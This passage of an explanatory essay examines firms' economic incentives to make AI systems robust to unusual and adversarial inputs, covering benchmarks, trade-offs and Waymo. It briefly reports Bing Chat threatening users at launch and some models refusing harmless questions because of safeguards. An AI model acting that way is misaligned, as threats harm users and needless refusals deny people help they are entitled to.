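# Why and when firms make AI systems robust to unusual inputs

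## What robustness to unusual inputs is, and when it pays a firm

Robustness is how well an AI system keeps to an acceptable standard on inputs unlike those its developers used to train and test it. Developers train most current AI systems on examples, such as photographs, driving recordings, patient records or text, until the systems handle those examples well. A system trained this way may still fail on a flooded road, a badly lit photograph or a conversation that has gone on for hours. Engineers can make such failures rarer in several ways, but all of them cost money, and some make the product slower, more cautious or narrower in its uses. How robust a system is therefore depends partly on whether the firm has a reason to pay for robustness.

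### How inputs come to be unusual

A system's training distribution is the range and frequency of the inputs its developers trained it on. Frequency matters because a driving system trained on a million hours of recordings has little chance to learn about snow if only twenty of those hours show it. Researchers call an unusual input, meaning one unlike those in the training distribution, "out-of-distribution".

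*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that even a stop sign can be an unusual input. It may be tilted, half hidden by a branch or shown on an LED panel. Sometimes a driver should ignore it, because it is on a shirt, on the side of a bus or held upside down by a traffic officer. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) also uses stop signs to explain why systems fail. A car trained only on red octagonal signs may have learned to stop at red octagons. Within the training distribution, that rule gives the same answers as the correct one, so ordinary tests don't expose the error. The two rules give different answers when a stop sign has another shape or colour.

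Cars encounter most odd stop signs by chance, but an adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately shaped to make a system fail. Spammers, for example, misspell words and pad their messages until a filter lets them through. Steinhardt (2020), in the lecture notes *Robustness and Distribution Shift*, names spam detection and face recognition as applications where defence against such inputs is particularly important. For a firm, much of the difference is in frequency. It can try to estimate from its records how often odd stop signs turn up, whereas a spammer who finds a wording that works will send it many times. Still, Steinhardt notes that solutions to the two problems are often similar, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that designing a system to withstand the worst adversarial inputs may also prepare it for the worst that occur by chance.

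Inputs can also become unusual because the world changes. Distribution shift is a change in the inputs a system meets between training and use, and a large one happened in early 2020. In less than a week at the end of February, products related to COVID-19 filled the top ten Amazon searches in several countries, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Software trained on normal shopping to manage stock, detect fraud and do marketing worked less well. Featurespace, which sells fraud detection to financial and insurance companies, revamped its models of customer behaviour, according to deeplearning.ai's *new behaviors derail old training*. Such a shift can cause errors even if no single purchase is strange. For example, a program that treats a sudden bulk order as a sign of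 a stolen card works only while bulk orders are rare.

Most benchmarks measure only peak performance, meaning how well a system does on ordinary inputs or on its best attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between peak and dependable performance. The researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants, and put each question to 18 language models several times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four variants right on four tries each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The researchers had kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. They do show that a model with a high score on one try can still be quite unreliable. A few of the failures resemble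 the red octagon. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a false premise, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed.

A robust system need not do equally well in all conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply a standard from older safety engineering, which is whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly when conditions depart from normal. They study agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and divide an agent's success rate under a disturbance by its success rate in normal conditions. An agent that finishes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% after someone rewords the instructions would score 0.75. The agents they tested coped well with broken tools and rearranged data. Several did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased the request,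 which is surprising because a human assistant would find that the easiest of the three to handle.

### Three things a firm can buy

The most direct way for a firm to make a system robust is to train and test it on a wider range of inputs. Developers can collect rare cases, simulate them, or use adversarial training, in which they generate inputs that make the system fail and then train it on those inputs. Most of the expense comes before release, for data, computing and staff time. Delaney and colleagues add that robustness work sometimes lowers peak performance, because a system that must handle a wider range of inputs becomes more conservative. Developers also cannot list every input in advance, so wider training reduces the number of surprises but does not eliminate them.

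A firm can instead accept that the system will fail on some inputs, and pay for a detector and a fallback. When the detector flags an input as too unusual, the system does something safe. For example, a chatbot declines to comment, a car comes to a controlled stop, or a medical program passes the scan to a doctor. Because unusual inputs are rare, even a good detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose a system handles a million inputs a day, of which 100 are dangerously unusual, and its detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will cause about 10,000 needless stops or refusals a day to prevent 90 failures. The firm can make the detector less sensitive and let more failures through, or accept lower coverage, which is the share of inputs the system handles itself.

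Good detection would make that choice easier, but Delaney and colleagues described it as an unsolved problem in 2024. Progress since then has been uneven. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task and checked whether the ratings separated successes from failures. Newer models were generally better at this in a simulated customer-service job. They were not noticeably better on a broader set of assistant tasks, and some of the most recent were worse.

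The last option is to narrow the system's operating domain, the conditions in which it is designed and permitted to work. A robotaxi firm can keep its cars out of snow, and the maker of a diagnostic program can exclude children. This avoids situations in which the system would fail without making the system itself any more robust, and the firm loses the business it turns away. The limit also works only if something enforces it, and since rain can start halfway through a trip, the firm usually needs a fallback as well.

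### What would make a firm pay

Delaney and colleagues reviewed the published safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and asked what reasons such companies have to do more of it. They considered reputation, regulation and usefulness, and judged that all three incentives favour work on robustness. Reputation matters because customers do not want a product that behaves wildly in odd situations. They give the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which embarrassed the company at its launch by threatening users. Regulation matters most for products such as driverless cars and surgical robots, where the law may require a firm to demonstrate robustness across all plausible scenarios. Usefulness matters because firms can use a robust system for higher-stakes work than a fragile one, and the reviewers think this will often be worth some loss of peak performance. These are the reviewers'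 judgements, and they did not measure how much each incentive affects a company's spending. They also deliberately left out the values of a company's leaders and staff.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives an older list of incentives, made up of market forces, liability law and regulation. Market forces cover roughly what Delaney and colleagues call reputation and usefulness. Liability, the duty to compensate people injured by a product, deserves its own category because it applies after harm has occurred, while much regulation applies before.

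That timing determines who bears the burden of proof. The party that bears it must show that a product is safe or defective, and loses if it can't. Before sale, a regulator can put the burden on the firm, so weak evidence of safety keeps the product off the market. In court, the injured person normally has to show that the product had a defect and that the defect caused the injury, so weak evidence protects the firm.

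Evidence about failures on unusual inputs is often weak, because the failure may have happened only once, in conditions that are hard to recreate, and the firm holds the logs and test results. A firm that must prove safety before sale has a reason to look for rare failures. If it only has to answer lawsuits, its incentives are more mixed, since a record of known failures may help the plaintiff.

### The choice as a sum

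For a firm that cares only about profit, the decision comes down to an inequality. It should invest in a robustness measure if

*failures avoided × harm per failure × share of the harm that returns to the firm > cost of the measure + profit lost on ordinary inputs*

The share that returns to the firm includes damages, fines, repairs and lost customers. The rest stays with whoever suffered it.

Suppose a firm could take a measure that prevents 40 failures a year, each of which does $50,000 of harm, for a total of $2 million. The engineering would cost $300,000 a year, and the more cautious product would earn $500,000 less on ordinary inputs, so the firm would give up $800,000. If the firm bears 20% of the harm, the measure would save it $400,000, so it declines. If it bears 50%, the measure would save it $1 million, so it invests and comes out $200,000 ahead. It breaks even at 40%. Society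 would gain $1.2 million a year from the measure in either case, because the total harm is the same whoever bears it.

The figure for society includes only the firm's losses from the more cautious product, but customers who wait longer or whom the system turns away lose something too. Here, their losses would have to exceed $1.2 million a year before the measure did more harm than good.

Firms have trouble estimating these terms. The number of failures avoided is hard to estimate because most of those failures have not happened yet, and Askell and colleagues warn that a company which is overconfident about its own system will underinvest even if it would bear the full cost of the harm. Harm per failure is an average, which is misleading here because most failures of AI agents are benign while some are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026). Forty failures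 at $50,000 each cost the same as 39 harmless ones and a single $2 million disaster, but the firm facing the disaster may see nothing wrong for months and conclude that its product is fine. Firms also bear a smaller share of the harm from the largest disasters, since no court can collect more than a company owns. Askell and colleagues expect firms to give such risks too little weight for that reason.

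The share of the harm that the firm pays for depends heavily on the burden of proof. If victims can prove their case after one failure in four and then recover their whole loss, the firm pays for 25% of the harm, which in the example is too little on its own to justify the robustness measure. Now suppose the same product earns $5 million a year and a regulator's pre-sale rule bars it from the market without the measure. The firm then compares a cost of $800,000 with the loss of $5 million, so the measure is worth buying even if the firm would never have had to pay for any of the harm.

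A robustness measure can greatly reduce a firm's profit on ordinary inputs, as when a robotaxi firm caps the speed of its cars to make them safer, an example that Askell and colleagues give. It can also increase that profit. If robustness lets a firm sell to hospitals that would otherwise have refused the product, the measure may pay for itself even without counting the failures it prevents. The two best-known views of the subject differ mainly on how often that happens.

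### Two expectations

The optimistic view is that technology companies will fund work on robustness themselves, because they cannot roll out AI products that break in new conditions. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued this in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), where he advised other researchers on which fields most need their help in reducing the risk of human extinction. He rated robustness to unusual inputs at 1 out of 10 for that purpose. In a table of scores he called "entirely subjective", he put the neglect of the field at 5 out of 10 for 2015, 3 for 2020 and a predicted 1 for 2030. His reason was that "myopic commercial incentives push so strongly in favor of progress on it". He added that progress would mostly help companies release more products sooner.

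Critch was scoring how neglected a research field was, not how robust the products on sale were. A field can be well funded and well staffed while firms ship fragile systems. His argument applies to products only under a further assumption, which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, identified in a reply under Critch's article. Critch seemed to assume that firms release a system once its reliability reaches some fixed level X. Better robustness research would then bring the release forward without changing the product's reliability. Christiano found it more plausible that firms weigh several qualities together and release when, say, the sum of reliability and speed reaches a level Y. On that model, if robustness becomes easier to achieve, a firm will make its product more reliable and give up some speed.

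Critch replied that he more or less believed in fixed-level release. He thought reliability mattered so much in decisions about real-world technology that one could roughly treat it as the only factor. The inequality above is closer to Christiano's view, in which robustness is one good among several and a firm invests in it until further investment is no longer profitable. Critch's view fits products that have no market below a certain standard.

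Hendrycks and colleagues, however, think that firms have incentives to make systems partly robust, but little incentive to prepare them for events outside past experience. Some arithmetic from Critch's article helps explain why. If AI systems perform an operation a million times, each instance has to be about 99.99994% safe for there to be even a 55% chance that none goes wrong. Customers cannot enforce that standard, because at 99.99% safety someone who uses a product 200 times has only a 2% chance of ever meeting a failure, even though a million uses produce about 100 of them. The standard the market sets may well satisfy most buyers while some people regularly get hurt. Another commenter on the article, Nisan, had a similar worry about AI alignment, and doubted that passing internal review and not immediately provoking lawsuits would make a product safe enough.

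Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, expect competition to lead firms to underinvest in safety, which for them largely means robustness. They begin with harm to outsiders. A brake fault, such as the one behind a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens, endangers pedestrians and other drivers as well as the buyer. Buyers can punish the maker by going elsewhere, but a pedestrian who isn't a customer can't, so the firm does not bear that part of the harm unless the law intervenes.

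Their next reason is that buyers often cannot observe safety. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary of the paper, concedes that people would not pay much for a car without working brakes. But brakes are easy to test, whereas hardly anyone can inspect a neural network, and a buyer who waits to see how often it fails exposes other people to the failures. Published scores may not help much. In the tests by Kelly and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 2.2 percentage points on a single try, and by 11.9 points when every try at every variant had to be right. A buyer who compared only the usual single-try scores would see less than a fifth of the larger gap, and would hardly pay extra for Astra.

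Pressure to be first to market can also lead a firm to release a model without enough testing. OpenAI's summary describes a hypothetical company with a very accurate image-recognition model that it has not adequately tested in the real world. Fearing that a competitor will reach the market first, the company releases the model and hopes that its limited in-house tests were enough. According to Askell and colleagues, when one firm cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals fall behind, which gives them a reason to cut theirs.

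The invented firm from before can show how strong the effect is. Let two such firms compete for a market worth $10 million a year. Each can be careful, at a cost of $800,000, or rush, in which case $1 million of harm returns to it. If they launch together they take $5 million each. If only one rushes, it launches first and takes $7 million. One firm's yearly profit, in millions of dollars, is then:

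| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Firm rushes | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Each firm earns more by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and make $4 million each. If both had been careful, each would have made $4.2 million. The same firm, bearing 50% of the harm, would have invested in robustness if it had been alone in the market. Even if it bore the entire $2 million of harm, it would still make more by rushing, because its gain comes largely from taking its rival's business. A regulator could raise each firm's earnings to $4.2 million by barring both from launching without the robustness work.

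Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom in this way. They think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and the market together make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Even a mature industry can still produce unsafe products. Hendrycks and colleagues blame the design of Boeing's 737 MAX on the company's effort to keep pace with competitors. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

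The argument depends on a real advantage in being first, and Askell and colleagues admit that there may not be one. Firms that come later can learn from the leader's mistakes, copy its research and wait for the rules to settle. In the invented market, both firms would do better to be careful if the first to launch took $5.1 million instead of $7 million. Askell and colleagues present their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. To see how bad things could get, they assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this. Even a company with good intentions has to balance them against its other goals. Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, said in an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025 that deciding what safety work to do is a smaller challenge than carrying it out within the competing constraints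 of a frontier AI company.

The two views differ most clearly on timing. If Critch is right, we would expect firms to do most of their robustness work before release, without being ordered to, whereas if Askell and colleagues are right, we would expect firms to do much of it only after a rule, a lawsuit or an accident. On the second view, firms would do the least where the harm falls on third parties and buyers cannot tell a robust product from a fragile one.

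Critch's level X would be low for an assistant whose user checks its output before it takes effect, and much higher for a car with nobody at the wheel. This difference may explain some recent evidence that seems to count against him. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability, which in their overall score combines robustness with consistency and predictability, had improved only a little while accuracy rose much faster. Firms sold AI systems in great numbers over the same period, so fragility cannot have kept these products off the market. But the researchers point out that many of the systems were assistants with users checking their output, such as coding tools. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but unacceptable if it works unattended.

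## What robustness costs in ordinary performance

A firm deciding how robust to make a system has to consider the profit it would lose on ordinary inputs, and researchers have long suspected that some loss of ordinary performance is unavoidable. They have tested this mainly on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes such as cats and lorries, because ordinary performance and robustness are both easy to measure there. A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures that it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an adversary has altered each picture in the most damaging way the test allows. The usual test limits the change to each pixel so that a person would hardly notice it. Since the adversary may also leave a picture alone, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. Robust accuracy covers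 only one kind of unusual input, so a car whose classifier scores highly might still fail in snow.

### An example in which the two conflict

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. The classifier has to guess a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It sees one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and many weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

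If there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03, any single one has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging all of them shrinks the noise a hundredfold, to a standard deviation of 0.01, while the mean stays at 0.03y. The average therefore has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations. A classifier that uses only the average is right 99.9% of the time, which is much better than the strong feature can do.

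Suppose an adversary can shift every feature by up to 0.06, or 2η. This is far too little to turn a strong feature of +1 into −1, but it can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces the classifier's accuracy from 99.9% to 0.1%.

Combining the strong and weak features doesn't solve the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that robust accuracy in this task is at most 19 times the standard error rate, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The limit arises because the classifier cannot distinguish an attacked input from an ordinary one on which the strong feature is wrong. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, and the weak features usually contradict it in those cases. A classifier with a 1% error rate can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these disagreements. An attack creates disagreements that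 look the same, but the strong feature is usually right in them. The classifier still follows it at most a fifth of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%.

At 96% standard accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. Raising standard accuracy from 96% to 100% therefore lowers that limit from 76% to zero. A classifier that ignores the weak features scores 95% on both standard and robust accuracy. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the task itself.

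Whether a firm should give up those four points depends on how often it expects attacks. If all errors do equal harm, a classifier that scores 95% on both ordinary and attacked inputs is better than one that scores 99% on ordinary inputs and 19% on attacked ones only when adversaries shape more than 5% of the inputs. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) point out that a self-driving car meets mostly regular street signs and rarely an adversarial one, so a designer may be tempted to forgo robustness altogether if it reduces accuracy on the regular signs.

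### Why real pictures may be different

However, Yang and colleagues doubt that image classifiers face this conflict. In each of four image collections, they looked for the closest two pictures from different classes, measuring distance by the pixel in which the pictures differ most. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the closest such pair of training pictures was 0.21 apart, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel by at most 0.031, so even if an adversary moved both pictures towards each other, they would stay about 0.15 apart.

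A classifier that assigned each picture to the nearest class would withstand that attack. Yang and colleagues prove that when classes lie far enough apart, some classifier has both standard and robust accuracy of 100%. The task that Tsipras and colleagues built doesn't meet this condition, because its bell curves overlap and its adversary can shift each weak feature by the distance between the two classes' averages.

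But the proof shows only that a good classifier exists. To use the one in the proof, a developer would need to know the distance from a new picture to every possible picture of a cat, and CIFAR-10 contains only a few thousand cats. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the same point about human vision, which proves that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Although ordinary training produces accurate classifiers, it doesn't follow that a developer can train one that is also robust.

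Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and it labelled 94% of new pictures correctly but none under attack. The output of such a network can change sharply between two nearly identical pictures. Adversarial training smoothed the output but lowered accuracy on new, unattacked pictures to 84%. The network then withstood attacks on about 93% of the pictures it had trained on but only 44% of new ones, so much of its robustness did not carry over.

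Some of that loss was avoidable. Standard and robust accuracy both improved when the researchers added dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. On photographs of house numbers, dropout raised one robust training method's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.7% standard accuracy, so the gap narrowed to 2.6 percentage points. This supports the view that the trade-off in image classifiers comes at least partly from immature methods, though it doesn't show that better methods would remove it.

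### How far the cost has fallen

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks progress on CIFAR-10 against an adversary who may change each pixel by about 3% of its range. The table shows its top entry as of April 2026, some older entries, and one that combines two networks. The last column, calculated from those scores, gives the share of inputs that adversaries would have to alter before the robust network made fewer errors overall than the ordinary one.

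| Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% | – |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 15% |
| Leading entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 5% |
| Leading entry from 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 2% |
| Record holder, from 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 1.5% |
| Accurate and robust networks combined, 2024 | 95.23% | 68.06% | 0% |

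In six years, the loss of standard accuracy fell from more than seven points to about one. The combined system is more accurate than the ordinary network on ordinary pictures, but it requires running more than one network and loses some robust accuracy. If lost standard accuracy were the only drawback of robustness, firms would have less reason to refuse it than they had in 2018.

Much of the burden has shifted from accuracy to training data and network size. The record holder's developers trained it with 300 million synthetic pictures, or 6,000 for every real photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set. It is also much larger than the ordinary network in the table, and an ordinary network of the same size might score higher. An adversary can still fool the record holder on about a quarter of pictures. Yang and colleagues add that small changes to pixels are only a small part of the attacks a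 real system might face.

### New hospitals and new cameras

Many unusual inputs arise without an adversary, and robustness to these usually conflicts less with ordinary performance. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. They tested the models on familiar data and on shifted data, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. Accuracy was often much lower on the shifted data, but the models that did best on familiar data also did best there. A straight line fitted to the rescaled scores accounted for 98% of the variation for the satellite images, but the fit was looser for the wildlife photographs.

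Miller and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern, so competition on ordinary accuracy cannot be relied on to make systems more robust to natural shifts at no extra cost. In one case, they trained models to spot tumours in tissue samples from several hospitals and tested them on samples from a new hospital, where staff stained and photographed the tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from 95% down to about 50%, which is no better than chance. A buyer who saw only the accuracy on the familiar hospitals could not have told which of these models would work well at the new one.

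Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found a trade-off in the same tissue data. They retrained the last layer of ten trained networks many times each, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. Four of five other datasets also showed inverse patterns, to varying degrees.

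Their explanation, like the example with the weak features, is that a model may learn to associate a background with an object, which raises its score while the two appear together and misleads it when they don't. More of the same data would not help, since it would have the same bias. Mislabelled or otherwise noisy data can add to the problem. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noise together with irrelevant features can be enough to make accuracy on familiar and shifted data move in opposite directions.

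Teney and colleagues also explain why earlier studies saw no such trade-off. Researchers often train every model for the same length of time, or keep only the models that are most accurate on familiar inputs. When Teney and colleagues pooled all their networks but kept only the versions trained for ten passes, the trade-off no longer appeared in their results. A firm that picks the version with the best ordinary score may likewise discard its most robust models without knowing it.

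The two studies are compatible if the size of the shift matters. Teney and colleagues suggest that accuracy on ordinary inputs and accuracy on shifted inputs rise together under mild shifts but tend not to under larger ones, with adversarial inputs as an extreme case. They admit that nobody knows how common the inverse pattern is, where one accuracy rises as the other falls. This tradeoff is not a fixed limit, because the best methods for the tissue data, which build in knowledge about the task, beat all their models on both kinds of accuracy.

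Some methods improve robustness with little loss of ordinary accuracy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a Stanford study of more than 500 image models on three tasks, including cancer classification. The Stanford team scored each model on five aspects of reliability, including accuracy on slightly changed data, detection of very unusual data and resistance to adversaries. Most changes to training improved only one of the five, so a firm that improves one kind of robustness shouldn't assume that it has improved the others. But starting from a model already trained on a broad collection of data improved the reliability scores together, with a small loss of accuracy on familiar data.

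### Letting the system abstain

A system can also make fewer errors by handing difficult inputs to a person, but this reduces its coverage, the share of inputs it handles itself. Suppose a program reads 10,000 forms a day and rates its confidence in each reading. It misreads 1% of the 7,000 forms with high ratings, 8% of the 2,000 with fairly high ratings, and 35% of the remaining 1,000. A clerk can read any form without error for $2, and each misread form does $50 of harm.

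| Coverage | Misread forms | Error rate on forms it handles | Firm's daily cost if it bears all the harm | Firm's daily cost if it bears a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 580 | 5.8% | $29,000 | $2,900 |
| 90% | 230 | 2.6% | $13,500 | $3,150 |
| 70% | 70 | 1.0% | $9,500 | $6,350 |

A firm that bears all the harm does best at 70% coverage. It should give the clerk any form with more than a 4% chance of error, because the expected harm then exceeds the clerk's $2 cost. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm should use the clerk only if the chance of error is above 40%. No form is that risky, so the program reads them all. Both firms have the same program and would report the same accuracy. A robotaxi also gives up coverage when it stops and waits, as does a medical device when it rejects a blurred eye photograph.

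The example depends on confidence ratings that separate good readings from bad ones. If the ratings were random, handing over 1,000 forms would prevent about 58 errors instead of 350. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents and found uneven progress on this kind of separation, but clearer progress on calibration, which is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. Calibration alone doesn't help much in choosing what to hand over. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't be used to predict which tasks will fail.

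*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 image models and shows that detecting unusual inputs is a different problem from detecting likely errors. One common detector treats low confidence as the sign of an unusual picture. It was fairly good at spotting the model's mistakes, but it tended to confuse unusual pictures with ordinary ones that the model had mislabelled. Another detector ranked an ordinary picture as more familiar than an unusual one about 90% of the time, whether or not the model had labelled the ordinary picture correctly, but it did no better than chance at spotting mistakes among ordinary pictures. A firm that wants protection from both problems may need two detectors, each with its own false alarms. Higher accuracy doesn't reliably bring better detection. The two rose together loosely among models up to about 76% accuracy, but the relationship did not simply continue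 above that level.

### Getting easy questions right every time

The trade-off with ordinary performance looks different for language models, because their developers can often make them more reliable by using more computing. The evidence comes from Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions by Kelly and colleagues on which even the best models did noticeably worse when they had to be right consistently. The researchers based the test on the kinds of model mistakes that people had shared on social media after new models came out. They gave one question from each group of four variants to four people, who had no calculator or internet access, and kept the group only if at least three answered correctly. People were right 91% of the time on the questions that were kept. The best models did better than that on single tries, but nobody tested whether people would also be right on every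 variant repeatedly.

The consistency test is strict because a model must give 16 correct answers to pass a group, so small error rates add up. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each answer right would pass 85% of the groups. Actual failures were less evenly spread. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on every try, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few problems.

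Letting models reason for longer made many of them more consistent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 63% of the groups at its low setting and 81% at its high one, and its single-try accuracy rose from 91% to 96%. Its peak performance didn't fall, but it generated an average of about 6,600 tokens, or word fragments, while reasoning, up from 29. Longer reasoning helped much less with some other inputs and models. Carbon's score rose by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only three on questions about reading images. Gemini 4 Neon used more than 12 times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest and became no more consistent. Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers, so a firm can't fix most of these failures just by paying for more reasoning.

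Models also rarely used the option to abstain, declining to give a definite answer in only 4% of the wrong responses. Some Anthropic models did refuse a few harmless questions because of their safeguards, which lowered their consistency scores by up to about 4.5 points.

### Agents that must succeed on every run

An agent's error costs a firm more than a chatbot's wrong answer if it changes a customer's booking or sends a payment, because the firm may be unable to undo it. Several research groups in 2026 therefore ran agents on the same tasks repeatedly. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. The Chinese model Kimi-K3 completed 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but only 18% in all 20 runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success, at 58%, and second on tasks completed in all 20 runs, at 47%.

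The gap is sometimes smaller. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which covers 467 long tasks with software tools, the leading models' scores fell by only 1.8 to 3.8 points when all five runs had to succeed, while the score of the small model gpt-5.4-mini fell by 26.3. On this evidence, buyers of cheap models may get much less consistent results than buyers of the strongest ones.

Rabanser and colleagues, however, found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The disagreement probably comes partly from how they measure consistency. They score an agent on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails on all five. A weak model can therefore score as very consistent by failing the same tasks every time. Consistent failure helps a firm learn which tasks to keep away from the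 agent, but it doesn't help a customer who needs the task done. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a problem.

Newer models seem to be improving on simple questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 50% of the groups in Humanity's First Exam, and Fable 5.2 passed 74%. OpenAI's Astra improved from 83% in version 6 to 92% in version 6.2. Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability, but they tested older models on longer tasks, so neither result refutes the other.

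### What firms choose when buyers see only the peak

Suppose a firm has two versions of an agent and can release one. Version A has a 90% chance of success on every run of every task. Version B always succeeds on 85% of tasks and always fails on the rest. On a benchmark with one run per task, A scores five points higher. If a customer needs five successful runs in a row, A manages this on 59% of tasks and B on 85%. Customers can also learn which tasks B fails and do those themselves, whereas A could fail on any task. A firm whose customers compare single-run scores will still tend to release A.

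Scores that count a task as solved if any of several tries succeeds favour A even more. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) argues that such scores encourage firms to release fragile agents too early. Its example is an agent that succeeds at least once in three tries on 97% of tasks but three times in a row on only 34%, as expected with a 70% chance of success on each try. Retries are reasonable when a program can check the answer before anyone acts on it, as with much computer code, but they don't help once the agent has already acted, for example by sending a payment.

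Benchmarks of this kind discourage firms from making their models robust, because the rankings reflect any loss of ordinary performance but not the failures that robustness prevents. They can also mislead a firm that wants a robust product, if its engineers choose between versions by ordinary accuracy. The pressure to rank well doesn't always prevail. Humanity's First Exam comes mostly from researchers at Google DeepMind, but it reported OpenAI's models in the top two places. It also kept about 80% of its questions private, so that developers could not simply train their models on them.

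One remedy is to replace the ranking with a minimum. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that testers set the lowest acceptable results before the runs begin and report each measure separately. A high average could then no longer make up for poor consistency. Such a minimum requires a lot of testing. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), repeated runs of an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet gave varying results on 25% of 87 tasks in one round of tests, and on 46% in a separate round that used 50 of those tasks and the same configuration. A firm with a limit of 30% could have passed or failed the same agent, depending on which round it used.

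## Waymo: robotaxis and the rare events of city driving

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis whose passengers can't take over in unusual situations. It has no product to sell unless its cars can handle nearly everything that happens on a street, or at least fail without causing harm. If Andrew Critch is right that firms pay for robustness when they can't sell their products without it, Waymo will probably do much of the work before anyone requires it to.

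In California, Waymo also needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the vehicles and their operating domain, and the California Public Utilities Commission approves the plan for keeping passengers safe. On January 28, 2026, Waymo asked the commission to let it carry passengers in more of the state and in a new vehicle, the Ojai. The commission agreed on August 14, six and a half months later (California Public Utilities Commission, 2026).

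Rare events are a bigger problem for a large fleet than for any one driver. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to a company statement in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A situation that happens once in a million rides therefore comes up about every two weeks.

### Preparing for events the fleet has hardly met

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to record on real roads. Most firms train their simulators only on road recordings, which limits them to what their cars have already recorded. Waymo started instead with Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers then trained it further to generate the data that would come from Waymo's sensors, including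 cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

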